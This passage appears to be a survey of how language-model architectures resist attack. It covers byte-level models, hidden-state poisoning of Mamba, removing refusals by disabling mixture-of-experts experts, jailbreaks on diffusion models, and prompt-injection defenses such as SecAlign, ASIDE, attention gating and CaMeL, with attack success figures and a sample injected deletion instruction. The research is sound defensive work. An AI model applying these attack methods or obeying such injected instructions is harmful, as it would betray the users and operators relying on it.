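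| H-Net (two stages) on bytes | 57.4% | 32.1% | 57.1% | 38.0% |

Nobody searched for changes that would fool a particular model, although the paper describes these inputs as adversarial. Giving an ordinary transformer bytes instead of tokens barely changed its accuracy on noisy text and lowered its accuracy on clean text by 14 points. H-Net did better on both, but much of its gain on noisy text came from handling changed capitals. Its layers also differ from the transformer's, so the gain can't be attributed to bytes alone. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) likewise found the largest contrast on text in capitals, where a tokenizer-based model lost three times as much accuracy as a model that combines bytes and words. A newer design, in *Going Deeper With Memories* (November 2026), averaged 29.00% over clean and noisy HellaSwag, only 1.3 points above a transformer.

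In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) made the most closely matched comparison of tokenizers. They trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights, changing only the tokenizer. Native speakers then wrote realistic variations of simple questions in five languages, with typos, missing accents and informal spelling. The model that used ByT5's byte-level tokenizer lost 22% of its accuracy on average, compared with 24% across all 14 models. Three models with subword tokenizers matched the byte-level model, and the TokenMonster model lost 17%.

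TokenMonster has a fairly small vocabulary built only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did well because this vocabulary limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. The XGLM tokenizer, which first converts decorative characters into ordinary letters, lost 11% on text in such characters, compared with an average loss of 53%. Both examples fit Pruthi and colleagues' finding that mapping different spellings of the same thing to the same input helps.

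All 14 models were trained on the same number of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness. They call the tokenizer the dominant factor, ahead of model size. That claim seems too strong, because enlarging a model with Llama's tokenizer from 1 to 7 billion weights cut its loss from 26% to 22%, the same improvement as switching from that tokenizer to bytes.

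Programming tasks show a larger benefit. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-weight models with the same architecture and about the same computation. They then rewrote each problem in five ways that preserved its meaning and scored each model on its worst result. The tokenizer-based model's score fell from 32.9% on the original problems to 14.9%, and the byte-level model's fell from 26.2% to 18.7%. A third model, trained mostly on tokens but given only bytes when tested, matched the tokenizer-based model's 32.9% on the original problems and fell to 19.1%. Changes to spacing and indentation produced the largest differences. Taking the worst of five versions is stricter than taking an average, but the researchers didn't search for versions that would make each model fail.

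Byte-level models may also learn more from noisy training data. *MANTa* (2022) found that byte-based and subword models handled unfamiliar noise about equally well, but the byte-based ones did better after training on it. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), a subword Llama model still scored 46.59% on text with spaces between the letters after ten passes through noisy training data, while a version converted to bytes rose from 48.78% to 56.07%.

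### Removing the tokenizer under attack

A model that reads bytes has only one way to represent a given string, so an attacker can't change the segmentation without changing the text. Designs that group bytes inside the network also prevent this, although changes to the text could still affect the grouping.

Switching from subword tokens to bytes adds few or no new inputs for an attacker who can submit only text, because most modern subword tokenizers can already represent any string and usually give different strings different tokens. It removes many inputs for an attacker who can submit tokens. Pruthi and colleagues' results don't show that removing a subword tokenizer would give attackers more inputs, because the robust classifier in their test read whole words and merged the unknown ones. Switching to bytes also doesn't protect against a persuasive jailbreak in ordinary spelling, and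 a model can't identify who wrote an instruction any better from bytes than from tokens.

Switching to bytes could still make attacks easier or harder to find, but there seems to be no published test of this on modern models. A test would need two models trained the same way, one with a tokenizer and one without, and an attacker who searches for weaknesses in each. It would also have to limit the attack by its length in characters. If the attacker could add 20 symbols in both cases, the byte-level model would look safer simply because its attacker could write less. There are about 10⁴⁸ strings of 20 bytes, compared with about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. But 20 tokens of English are about as long as 80 bytes, and there are about 10¹⁹³ strings of 80 bytes.

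## Are language models without full attention harder to attack?

Most language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier token when processing a new one. This takes a lot of computation on long texts, so researchers have built state-space models, which instead carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. There is little evidence that these models are harder to attack. They seem to have a weakness of their own, in which a short phrase makes the model lose information it read earlier, but the best comparison with a transformer is too weak to show how much more vulnerable they are to this attack.

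### A memory that fades

For each token, a state-space layer computes

$$h_t=\bar A_t\,h_{t-1}+\bar B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t$$

x_t is the list of numbers for the current token, h_t is the memory and y_t is the output. Ā_t shrinks the old memory, and B̄_t sets how much of the new token enters the memory. With a decay factor of 0.9, about 35% of an old entry is left after ten tokens, compared with about 0.1% with a factor of 0.5.

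Early models such as S4 use the same decay for every token. Mamba, the best-known recent design, computes it from the token:

$$\bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_t A)$$

The entries of A are negative, and Δ_t is a positive step size that depends on x_t. A small step leaves the memory almost unchanged, while a large one clears most of it and writes in the new token. The model can therefore learn to ignore filler and retain a name.

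Attention keeps a record of every earlier token, while a state-space layer has only its current state, h_t. In a model with full attention, later text can draw attention away from a passage, but a question at the end can still lead the model back to it.

### Small disturbances

If two copies of the memory differ slightly and then receive the same tokens, each decay factor multiplies the difference, so it can't grow. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves a version of this for Mamba by showing that the model's largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which a small difference grows per token, is never positive.

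The experiments tested the effect of rounding error. Running Mamba in two lower-precision number formats changed its scores on a knowledge test by 0.10 and 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 points for the Pythia transformers, which were trained on the same text. Mamba was steadier than transformers when fine-tuned at low precision, but not clearly steadier in ordinary use.

The theorem is less informative about attackers because replacing a word is not a small change, and in Mamba it also changes the decay factors. It also limits growth from one token to the next, but not from one layer to the next.

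Training also seems to matter. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) estimated how strongly each token influences later memory and output in three Mamba models. Recent tokens had much more influence than old ones in all three. Only one model reduced the influence of its input when the text was noisy. One of the other two had the same design and size but was trained on different data.

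### Making a model forget

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether an attacker can clear the memory on purpose. Each prompt contained the abstract of a scientific paper, a short phrase from the attacker, six unrelated abstracts, and two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They tried seven phrases on 120 abstracts and scored the answers so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

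$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy}-0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

The main comparison was between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Under attack, Mamba's score fell 62%, from 0.242 to an average of 0.091, while Pythia's rose slightly.

The 62% figure overstates the effect. Across four versions of the test, some with added instructions to remember the abstract, Mamba could barely do the task even without an attack, answering 61.5% of the questions correctly. Five of the phrases lowered this by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, which is probably a real loss, and the other two made no significant difference.

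Pythia could hardly do the task. Its score of 0.033 corresponds to about 52% correct answers, so an attack could barely lower it. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added a stronger transformer, SmolLM3-3B, which scored 1.000 without an attack and never fell below 0.983. But SmolLM3-3B, unlike the other two models, had been trained to follow instructions, and the test was so easy for it that modest damage might not show. They know of no open Mamba of similar size with that training, so they base their claim more on the mechanism than on the comparison.

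One result suggests that Mamba's score didn't fall simply because the model followed an instruction to forget. A phrase stating that the earlier text was safe and permanently kept still lowered the score by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a matching phrase stating that the text was unsafe and deleted. The differences are small, though, and the researchers chose the second phrase because it did the most damage.

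A six-token string could leave the first layer's memory pointing in almost the same direction whether or not an abstract came before it (a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction). But most strings chosen for their effect on the first layer damaged the answers less than the ordinary phrases, so clearing that layer's memory isn't enough for an effective attack.

Le Mercier and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.97 between Mamba's scores and the size of the output of a middle layer, block 29. This figure seems to depend on an error that they describe and correct elsewhere in the paper: one phrase originally scored zero because the scoring program cut off the first letter of each answer. Calculated from their published layer measurements, the correlation is −0.97 with that zero included, but only about −0.10 with the corrected score (for the version of the test with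 a reminder before the questions). The layer may still affect Mamba's score, since text chosen to enlarge its output lowered the score to 0.117.

The seven phrases had inconsistent effects on the newer Mamba-2 design, and some raised its score. A search for phrases aimed specifically at Mamba-2 found 37 out of 95 that brought its score to zero. But its score without an attack was already low, at 0.117 or about 56% correct, so the drop was only roughly six to ten points.

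### Adding some attention back

Hybrid models combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, which can still access the original passage. Jamba-1.7-Mini, which has 52 billion weights and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, scored at least 0.99 with every phrase. One string containing a special end-of-text marker reduced its score to zero, but the same string did this to Pythia too, so state-space layers can't be the whole reason for the drop.

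Nemotron-3-Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. It scored 0.892 without an attack and at least 0.900 with six of the seven phrases. The other phrase lowered its score to 0.683, with correct answers falling from about 95% to 84%. Nobody searched for phrases aimed specifically at Nemotron, as was done for Mamba-2, so Nemotron may be less robust than these scores suggest.

Le Mercier and colleagues argue that Jamba's weakness appears when similar phrases come before a prompt injection. Combining several kinds of phrase raised the attack's success from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 on Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. However, the models differ in size and training, and the results for single kinds of phrase are less consistent. One kind multiplied the attack's success by about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger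 Llama, which has no state-space layers.

### Does stability make erasure possible?

The algebra that makes small disturbances fade also makes memories fade. After L more tokens, the memory is

$$h_{t+L}=\big(\bar A_{t+L}\cdots\bar A_{t+1}\big)\,h_t+\text{contributions from the new tokens}$$

If every new token shrinks the memory to at most a fraction ρ of its size, at most ρᴸ of h_t remains after L tokens. A disturbance to h_t shrinks by the same rule, because the layer processes it in the same way as the rest of the memory. With ρ = 0.5, six tokens reduce both to 1.6% or less.

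Le Mercier and colleagues use this to work out when new input outweighs the old memory:

$$L>\frac{\log\left(\lVert h_t\rVert/m\right)}{-\log\rho}$$

where m is the largest contribution that one of the attacker's tokens can make. If the old memory is 100 times as large as m, seven tokens are enough at ρ = 0.5, and 44 are enough at ρ = 0.9. Outweighing a memory isn't quite the same as erasing it, because later layers might still be able to use a faint remainder.

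The link between stability and forgetting is well established for recurrent networks, the wider family that includes state-space models. *Echoes of the Past* (2025) shows that a standard definition of uniform contraction is the same as a definition of forgetting the starting state. Song (2026) proved in *The Cost of Long Memory* that when the memory contracts by at least a factor ρ at every step, the influence of an input j steps back is at most a constant times ρʲ⁻¹. For an input 100 steps back, ρʲ⁻¹ is about 0.00003 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.91 at ρ = 0.999. A model that needs a long memory must therefore keep ρ close to 1, but then disturbances may hardly fade either.

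Mamba avoids this dilemma on ordinary text by setting the decay for each token, so it can hold a memory for a long time and clear it when something new matters. But this also gives an attacker some control over the decay. (Attention has a similar problem with images, where an adversarial patch can raise its own attention weight.) In S4, however, the memory fades at the same rate whatever the attacker writes.

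Contraction can suppress noise without erasing useful information if it acts only on the noisy parts of the memory. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, give an example with three numbers, one storing a value and two containing noise. Multiplying all three by 0.78 at each step suppressed the noise but raised the error in the stored value from 0.108 to 0.574. Removing only the two noisy numbers left the error at 0.108. But they also prove that no correction can remove a difference that affects future behavior without changing that behavior. An attacker who alters the stored value would therefore get past this kind of correction.

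The evidence doesn't clearly show that vulnerability only shifts, with state-space models losing some protection against erasure and gaining protection against small disturbances. The mathematics makes the loss plausible, but the rounding tests don't show that these models resist small deliberate changes better than transformers do.

### State-space classifiers under attack

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, tested small deliberate changes directly, using images. They fed CIFAR-10 pictures to small networks as sequences of 1,024 pixels and attacked them at about 8/255. Four of the networks used different state-space designs, and the fifth, Mega, combined a simple state-space layer with attention. The table shows robust accuracy at the point in training when each network did best against PGD:

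| Network | Ordinary training, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, PGD | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 0.96% | 36.19% | 30.90% | 30.55% |
| DSS | 0.62% | 37.31% | 31.65% | 32.55% |
| S5 | 0.48% | 31.49% | 28.89% | 26.56% |
| Mamba | 0.43% | 35.98% | 33.07% | 29.87% |
| Mega (with attention) | 0.84% | 40.53% | 25.79% | 37.50% |

With ordinary training, none of the designs had any useful robustness, so a stable memory did not protect them. Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps the most in adversarial training. That holds for TRADES, but with the usual adversarial training method, Mega had the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under PGD also fell to 30.68% by the end of training, a sign of overfitting.

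Relying on PGD would have been even more misleading on handwritten digits. After the usual adversarial training, all five networks had more than 99.8% accuracy under PGD but less than 1% under AutoAttack.

Qi and colleagues suspected that attention helped by rescaling the output of the state-space layer. They added a small module that does only this, and with TRADES it raised S4 to 35.92% and DSS to 37.56%, about the same as Mega. This suggests that attention helped through rescaling rather than through access to earlier positions. The module's benefit depended on the training method, since the same version lowered DSS from 31.65% to 28.48% with the usual adversarial training.

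They explain the weakness of pure state-space models by proving bounds on how much an attack can change the output. In a layer with fixed decay, the same numbers carry the image and the perturbation, so training can't easily suppress one without the other. For Mamba, they argue that the bound can become infinite as the step size Δ approaches zero, because the formula for B̄ divides by Δ. That looks wrong, because the formula also multiplies by quantities that shrink with Δ, so B̄ is approximately ΔB and goes to zero. However, after TRADES training, they measured the difference between clean and attacked sequences growing more than fortyfold across Mamba's state-space component, and that growth still needs an explanation.

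None of this compares state-space models with a plain transformer trained the same way. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) does compare VMamba, a state-space image classifier, with the transformer Swin. VMamba did better when the attacker could change only a few patches, but its lead depended on how many and probably on model size.

### Building contraction in

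If uncontrolled growth is the problem, a designer can forbid it. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, did this for a very small linear classifier that detects toxic comments. Suppose an attacker can change every number in every token's embedding by up to δ. If ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the decay matrix, is below 1, the attack can move each entry of the memory by at most

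$$r\le\frac{\delta\,\lVert B\rVert}{1-\lVert A\rVert}$$

however long the comment is. When this can't carry the final score across the decision threshold, the classifier's answer is certain to stay the same.

A training penalty lowered ‖A‖ from 1.091 to 0.999. The share of correctly classified comments with a guaranteed answer rose from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 25.7% at δ = 0.001. Over the classifier's 64 tokens, a factor of 1.091 could enlarge an early disturbance about 260 times, while a factor of 0.999 might shrink it by only 6%. So the guarantee doesn't seem to require a memory that fades quickly.

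However, the guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.0001, less than the effect of a typical typo, and the proof applies only to fixed linear layers, which excludes Mamba. Thapliyal also built a larger detector for jailbreak prompts, which the proof doesn't cover. Small changes to the embeddings lowered its average score only from 3.681 to 3.675. But attackers who replaced whole tokens got direct harmful requests past it 93.3% of the time without gradients and every time with them. Some replacements may have made the requests harmless, in which case the detector was right to change its answer. A simple logistic regression on the same embeddings detected jailbreaks at least as well as the larger detector.

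### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Two other designs usually keep attention but change something else. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, picks four of 60 experts in each layer and adds a shared expert that processes every token.

Refusals can depend on a small number of experts. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 22%. Operators can also weaken refusals unintentionally when they use fewer experts to make a model faster, a problem that *SafeStart* (2026) studies. *SEAL* (2026) found that safety training on Qwen1.5 gave a stronger defense when it changed the shared experts than when it changed only the ones the router picks. It also found that safety was less concentrated in some models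 than in others.

Those experiments show where refusals are stored, but not whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to attack than ordinary transformers. An attacker needs control of the model to disable experts, and someone with the weights of an ordinary transformer can train away its refusals too. A fair test would compare models with and without experts after the same safety training.

Diffusion language models start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks developed for left-to-right models worked less well on diffusion models. The GCG attack succeeded 16% of the time against the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in earlier work on Llama-3-8B. Signs of compliance sometimes appeared in the early steps and gave way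 to a refusal later. But a different and simple kind of prompt worked much better, even against Google's Gemini Diffusion, whose weights are not public. Some of the apparent robustness therefore came from using attacks made for a different design.

The training wasn't matched in these comparisons either. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it has no left-to-right counterpart. Dream, another diffusion model, would allow a closer comparison because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, according to *DiffRetriever* (2026). Dream's extra diffusion training would still be a difference between the two. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares small models of both kinds trained on identical data with the same settings, but it measures their fluency and variety, not their resistance to attack.

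## Can a model be built to keep instructions apart from data?

Designers can make a language model much less likely to follow instructions hidden in the material it reads, and part of that improvement comes from the architecture. But strong attacks still sometimes succeed against every design tried so far, and the designs tend to make models leave out text they should have kept. Firm guarantees require software outside the model, and they cover only the actions the model can take, not whether it accepts false information.

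### One stream of text

A language model receives instructions and outside text as one sequence, with markers where each part begins, and looks up every token in the same table of embeddings. The word "send" therefore becomes the same list of numbers whether the user typed it or an attacker hid it in a web page, and the two cases can be distinguished only by the markers and the context.

Models seem to rely more on context, such as a text's style, than on the markers that label its role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a text's role (such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning) from a model's internal activations. The training texts differed only in their markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. When a whole conversation was then marked as user text, the classifiers still gave passages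 in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the injections' success rate was 2% where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Ordinary computers once had a similar problem. They kept programs and data in the same memory, and attackers supplied data that the processor ran as code. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, recall that in 2003 processors gained a way to mark regions of memory as non-executable. Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory, so this protection had to be combined with others.

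A processor can block data from being run as instructions because execution is a distinct step, but a language model has no such step. It processes a request in an email with the same operations it uses for the user's request, and it has to understand the email's request to translate or summarize it. A label marking the email as data is only another input to the model's learned computation, which may give it too little weight. It can also be unclear which instructions a model should follow. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user may want an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page.

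### Training a standard model to respect the markers

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, that leave the transformer architecture unchanged. Both reserve special tokens to mark data and delete those tokens from outside text, so an attacker can't forge them. StruQ fine-tunes a model on ordinary examples mixed with examples whose data contains an instruction the model should ignore. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a response that follows the user over one that follows the injected instruction. A later version, Meta SecAlign, gives outside data its own role in the chat format, according to *Know Thy Enemy* (2026).

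StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success of known handwritten injections to nearly zero. GCG, the gradient attack on text, still succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign. Pandya and colleagues then used a white-box attack designed for transformers to reach success rates of up to 70% against these defenses, much as adaptive attacks had broken many image defenses.

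### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model's input layer instead. Their design leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens alone and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, the rotation is

$$(x_1,\,x_2)\;\mapsto\;(-x_2,\,x_1)$$

Suppose the embedding of "send" is (3, 1). ASIDE leaves it unchanged in an instruction but rotates it to (−1, 3) in data. The two versions have the same length and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. If "mail" is (2, 2), it rotates to (−2, 2), and the distance between the two words is still √2. The rotation therefore keeps the relations among data words that the model learned in pre-training, although the model needs fine-tuning to use the rotated words. A real embedding has thousands of numbers, which ASIDE splits into pairs, rotating each pair in the same way.

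The application selects which tokens to rotate. For example, it might treat the user's request as instructions and every email as data. Nothing an attacker writes in an email can undo the rotation.

An earlier design, ISE, adds a learned list of numbers to the embedding of every token with a given role. If the list for data were (0.5, −0.2), "send" would become (3.5, 0.8) in data. This also gives a token different embeddings in the two roles, but training determines how far apart they are.

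### What the rotation achieved

Zverev and colleagues made three versions of each of six models with 7 to 13 billion weights: a standard one, one with learned offsets and one with ASIDE. They fine-tuned every version from a pre-trained model without safety training, using the same 51,800 instructions and answers, none of which contained an attack. For each version they kept the training settings that gave the lowest error on held-out examples. The standard version also had markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The versions are about as well matched as those in the best comparisons of image classifiers.

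The separation test places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is among the instructions but not when it is in the data. ASIDE raised the score on every model, by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Learned offsets gave no consistent gain, and on Qwen3 8B they lowered the score from 45.3% to 34.7%.

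ASIDE also made prompt injections less successful. These are the average attack success rates over the six models (for learned offsets, calculated from the results for each model):

| Test | Standard | Learned offsets | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, attacks in ordinary text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in program code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's attacks, after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
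| StruQ's attacks, before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The averages combine very different results across models. On StruQ's attacks placed after the data, ASIDE cut the success rate from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. On the last test, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral, and Llama 2 7B did worse with ASIDE than without it.

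The largest separation gain also calls for some caution, because Mistral with ASIDE followed only 25.3% of the test instructions it was supposed to follow, compared with 45.0% for the standard version. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle measure, since another test of usefulness showed a slight improvement. Usefulness mostly changed little in the other models.

Two further experiments support the claim that the rotation itself helps. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected tokens ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, ASIDE models obeyed the injections almost twice as often. They also trained classifiers to tell instructions from data using the activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With learned offsets, the classifiers were perfect at first but fell to about the standard model's level in later layers. With ASIDE, they stayed more accurate throughout.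 The drop in later layers may explain why the offsets helped so little.

Zverev and colleagues used only fixed attacks in these tests, with no injections optimized against ASIDE. The results show that ASIDE makes ordinary injections less likely to work, but not how well it would resist an attacker who knows about the rotation. The 4.9% should therefore count as a best case.

ASIDE may also be hard to add to a model that can already reason and use tools. Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, and the resulting model could no longer use tools properly. It completed about 10% of tasks on AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, and almost none on three other tests. ASIDE required them to retrain all 21 billion weights, and their training examples were short, single exchanges. The damage could therefore come from this narrow training as much as from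 the rotation.

### The argument that separation is impossible

Pant and colleagues argue that no model of the usual kind can fully prevent prompt injection. Their argument applies to models with three properties: instructions and outside text pass through the same embeddings and layers, nothing in the design forces the two to stay apart, and those same layers produce the model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or save something to memory.

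They require such decisions to depend only on what the outside text means, so the model must make the same decisions if an attacker rewrites an email without changing its meaning. The proof that nobody can guarantee this has three steps.

1. The model can't always tell where text came from. If instructions and outside text are equally common, even the best possible test of origin makes errors at a rate of

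$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

   where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two produce identical internal numbers and 1 if their internal numbers never coincide. At 0.9, the test is wrong 5% of the time. For single tokens TV must be below 1, because the same words occur in both.

2. Outside text affects the decisions. Attention gives it some weight when the model produces an answer, and a model that gave it none couldn't summarize an email.

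3. Training can't cover every wording. A message has endless rewordings, and good behavior on the finite number seen in training doesn't guarantee good behavior on the rest.

The conclusion is sound if it means that training examples alone can't guarantee safety, but that is true of almost anything a network learns. Pant and colleagues go further and call perfect prevention mathematically impossible, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that an attack exists. The first step of their argument is also weaker for whole passages than for single tokens, because for passages they assume that the internal numbers overlap. They support this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, but they compared collections of system prompts with collections of user messages, which differ in content as well as origin.

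Their requirement also isn't quite the same as resisting prompt injection. An assistant that transferred money whenever someone requested it by email, in any wording, would satisfy it perfectly. They describe the requirement as a minimum, so meeting it wouldn't make a model safe.

ASIDE doesn't seem to escape the theorem, though Pant and colleagues say it does because it gives the two kinds of token different embeddings that an attacker can't forge. Their exemption requires a label that survives every layer and that attention can't alter, whereas ASIDE rotates the embeddings once and lets later layers mix them. The rotation does remove the overlap between single tokens in step 1, but steps 2 and 3 still apply. Their reasoning would also exempt learned offsets, which barely helped. Even if ASIDE does escape the theorem, that wouldn't show that it is safe, since it still fails in some cases.

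### Limiting attention to outside text

Newer designs apply the labels inside the attention layers, where outside text gains its influence. Shilov and colleagues gave every attention head (one of the many parallel attention operations in a layer) a small set of learned gates. If z_j is a head's usual score for token j, the head's attention to that token becomes

$$a_j=\frac{g_j\,e^{z_j}}{\sum_k g_k\,e^{z_k}}$$

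where the gate g_j lies between 0 and 1 and depends on whether the token is trusted. Suppose a head gives equal scores to one word of the user's request and one word of an injection. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the user's word gets 91% of the attention instead of 50%. But an attacker who can raise the injected word's score by 2.3 brings the two back to equal, because e^2.3 is about 10. The gate therefore makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

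Each head has its own gates, which can block outside text in some heads and let it through in others. The design adds only 46,080 parameters to Llama-3.3-70B and leaves its original weights unchanged. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates with SecAlign's method and data, so the comparison with SecAlign is fairly well matched.

The first test was a black-box attack in which one language model learns by trial and error to write injections that work on another. The strongest version succeeded 97% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. These figures may overstate the gates' robustness. Attackers trained against SecAlign did better against the gated models than attackers trained on the gated models themselves, probably because those trained on the gated models succeeded too rarely to learn much.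 An attack with a better way to learn might succeed more often.

The white-box results are less encouraging. An AI system spent 50 rounds improving an attack on the gated GPT-OSS-20B, and the attack still reached a 50% success rate. It needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model or SecAlign, which is a modest obstacle for an attacker who has the weights.

The gates did much less harm to ordinary abilities than the other defenses. With five worked examples before each question on a hard knowledge test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 68.3% undefended, 67.2% with gates, 59.4% with SecAlign and 52.1% with ASIDE. But on one test of agents, Llama-3.3-70B's task success rate fell from 33.7% to 18.3% with gates. GPT-OSS-20B also warned users about only 3.1% of injections, down from 11.0%. The gates need ordinary attention scores, so they wouldn't work directly in a model built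 only from state-space layers.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combined learned role embeddings with a penalty on attention to untrusted tokens. They also trained a control model on the same data without either. The two models were about equally robust to attacks like those in training, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. On Mistral-7B, an unfamiliar set of attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time without a defense, 17.8% against the control and 0.03% against the full design. When GCG was aimed directly at each version of Llama-3-8B, the corresponding rates were 50.7%, 3.2% and 1.4%, so training accounted for most of the reduction in that case.

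The design suppresses everything labeled untrusted, so the near-zero rates don't show that the model can safely read untrusted text. In the training data, Zhang and colleagues gave that label only to the injected instruction and treated the rest of the document as trusted. In a real application, the developer wouldn't know which sentence was the attack. If the developer labeled a whole email untrusted, the model might ignore the information the user wanted along with the injection.

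*Semantic Overlays* (2026) marks untrusted text while leaving the model's own weights frozen. The GCG attack succeeded on all 50 test items without the marking, on 36 with it, and on 7 after adversarial training of the marking. Adversarial training therefore helped more than the marking alone, just as it helped more than architecture in image classifiers.

### Ignoring the text instead of obeying it

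An attack success rate doesn't show whether a model handled an injected sentence properly or ignored it. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed a test that does. For example, a model is asked to list every university in a document that contains the injected question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has obeyed the injected question. One that includes Stanford in the list has treated the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it.

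Their results for Llama 3.1 8B over 1,168 such tasks were:

| Version | Obeyed the insertion | Ignored it | Treated it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Learned offsets (ISE) | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can obey a sentence and also treat it as data, and some answers fit none of the columns.)

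All three defenses made the model obey fewer insertions and ignore more, which replaces one kind of failure with another, though SecAlign also increased the share that the model handled correctly. Learned offsets look much better here than in Zverev and colleagues' tests, possibly because the undefended model had different fine-tuning, which the earlier comparison controlled for. Hermon and colleagues used fixed insertions, so their obedience figures are also best cases.

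Further training can reduce the loss of legitimate text. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to prefer treating an insertion as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, which this training did not include, the share of ignored insertions fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the model still obeyed fewer than 1%.

How much text a model should be willing to lose depends on its job. If a suspicious sentence is an attack with probability α, dropping it is the cheaper choice when

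$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\text{drop}}}{C_{\text{drop}}+C_{\text{obey}}}$$

where C_drop is the cost of losing a harmless sentence and C_obey is the cost of obeying an attack. For an agent that makes payments, obeying might be 99 times as costly, so it should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A translator loses more by leaving sentences out and should keep nearly everything. No single setting built into a model can suit both.

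### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

An application can also limit what a model can do after it reads an injection. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts the information the program needs from outside text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against rules set in advance.

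Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Anna's address in an email and send her a report. One model writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the file. A second model reads the email to extract the address. An instruction in the email to delete the user's files has no effect, even if neither model detects the attack, because the first model never reads the email and the second can't delete anything. The email could still cause the second model to extract the attacker's address, so the system also needs a rule such as sending files only to known contacts.

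The guarantee therefore depends on rules that someone has to write. It also doesn't cover the content of an answer, so an injected sentence could still distort a summary. The design is less flexible because the first model must plan the steps without seeing the outside text. It doesn't suit a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the steps depend on the email. Running two models and checking each action also takes more computation.

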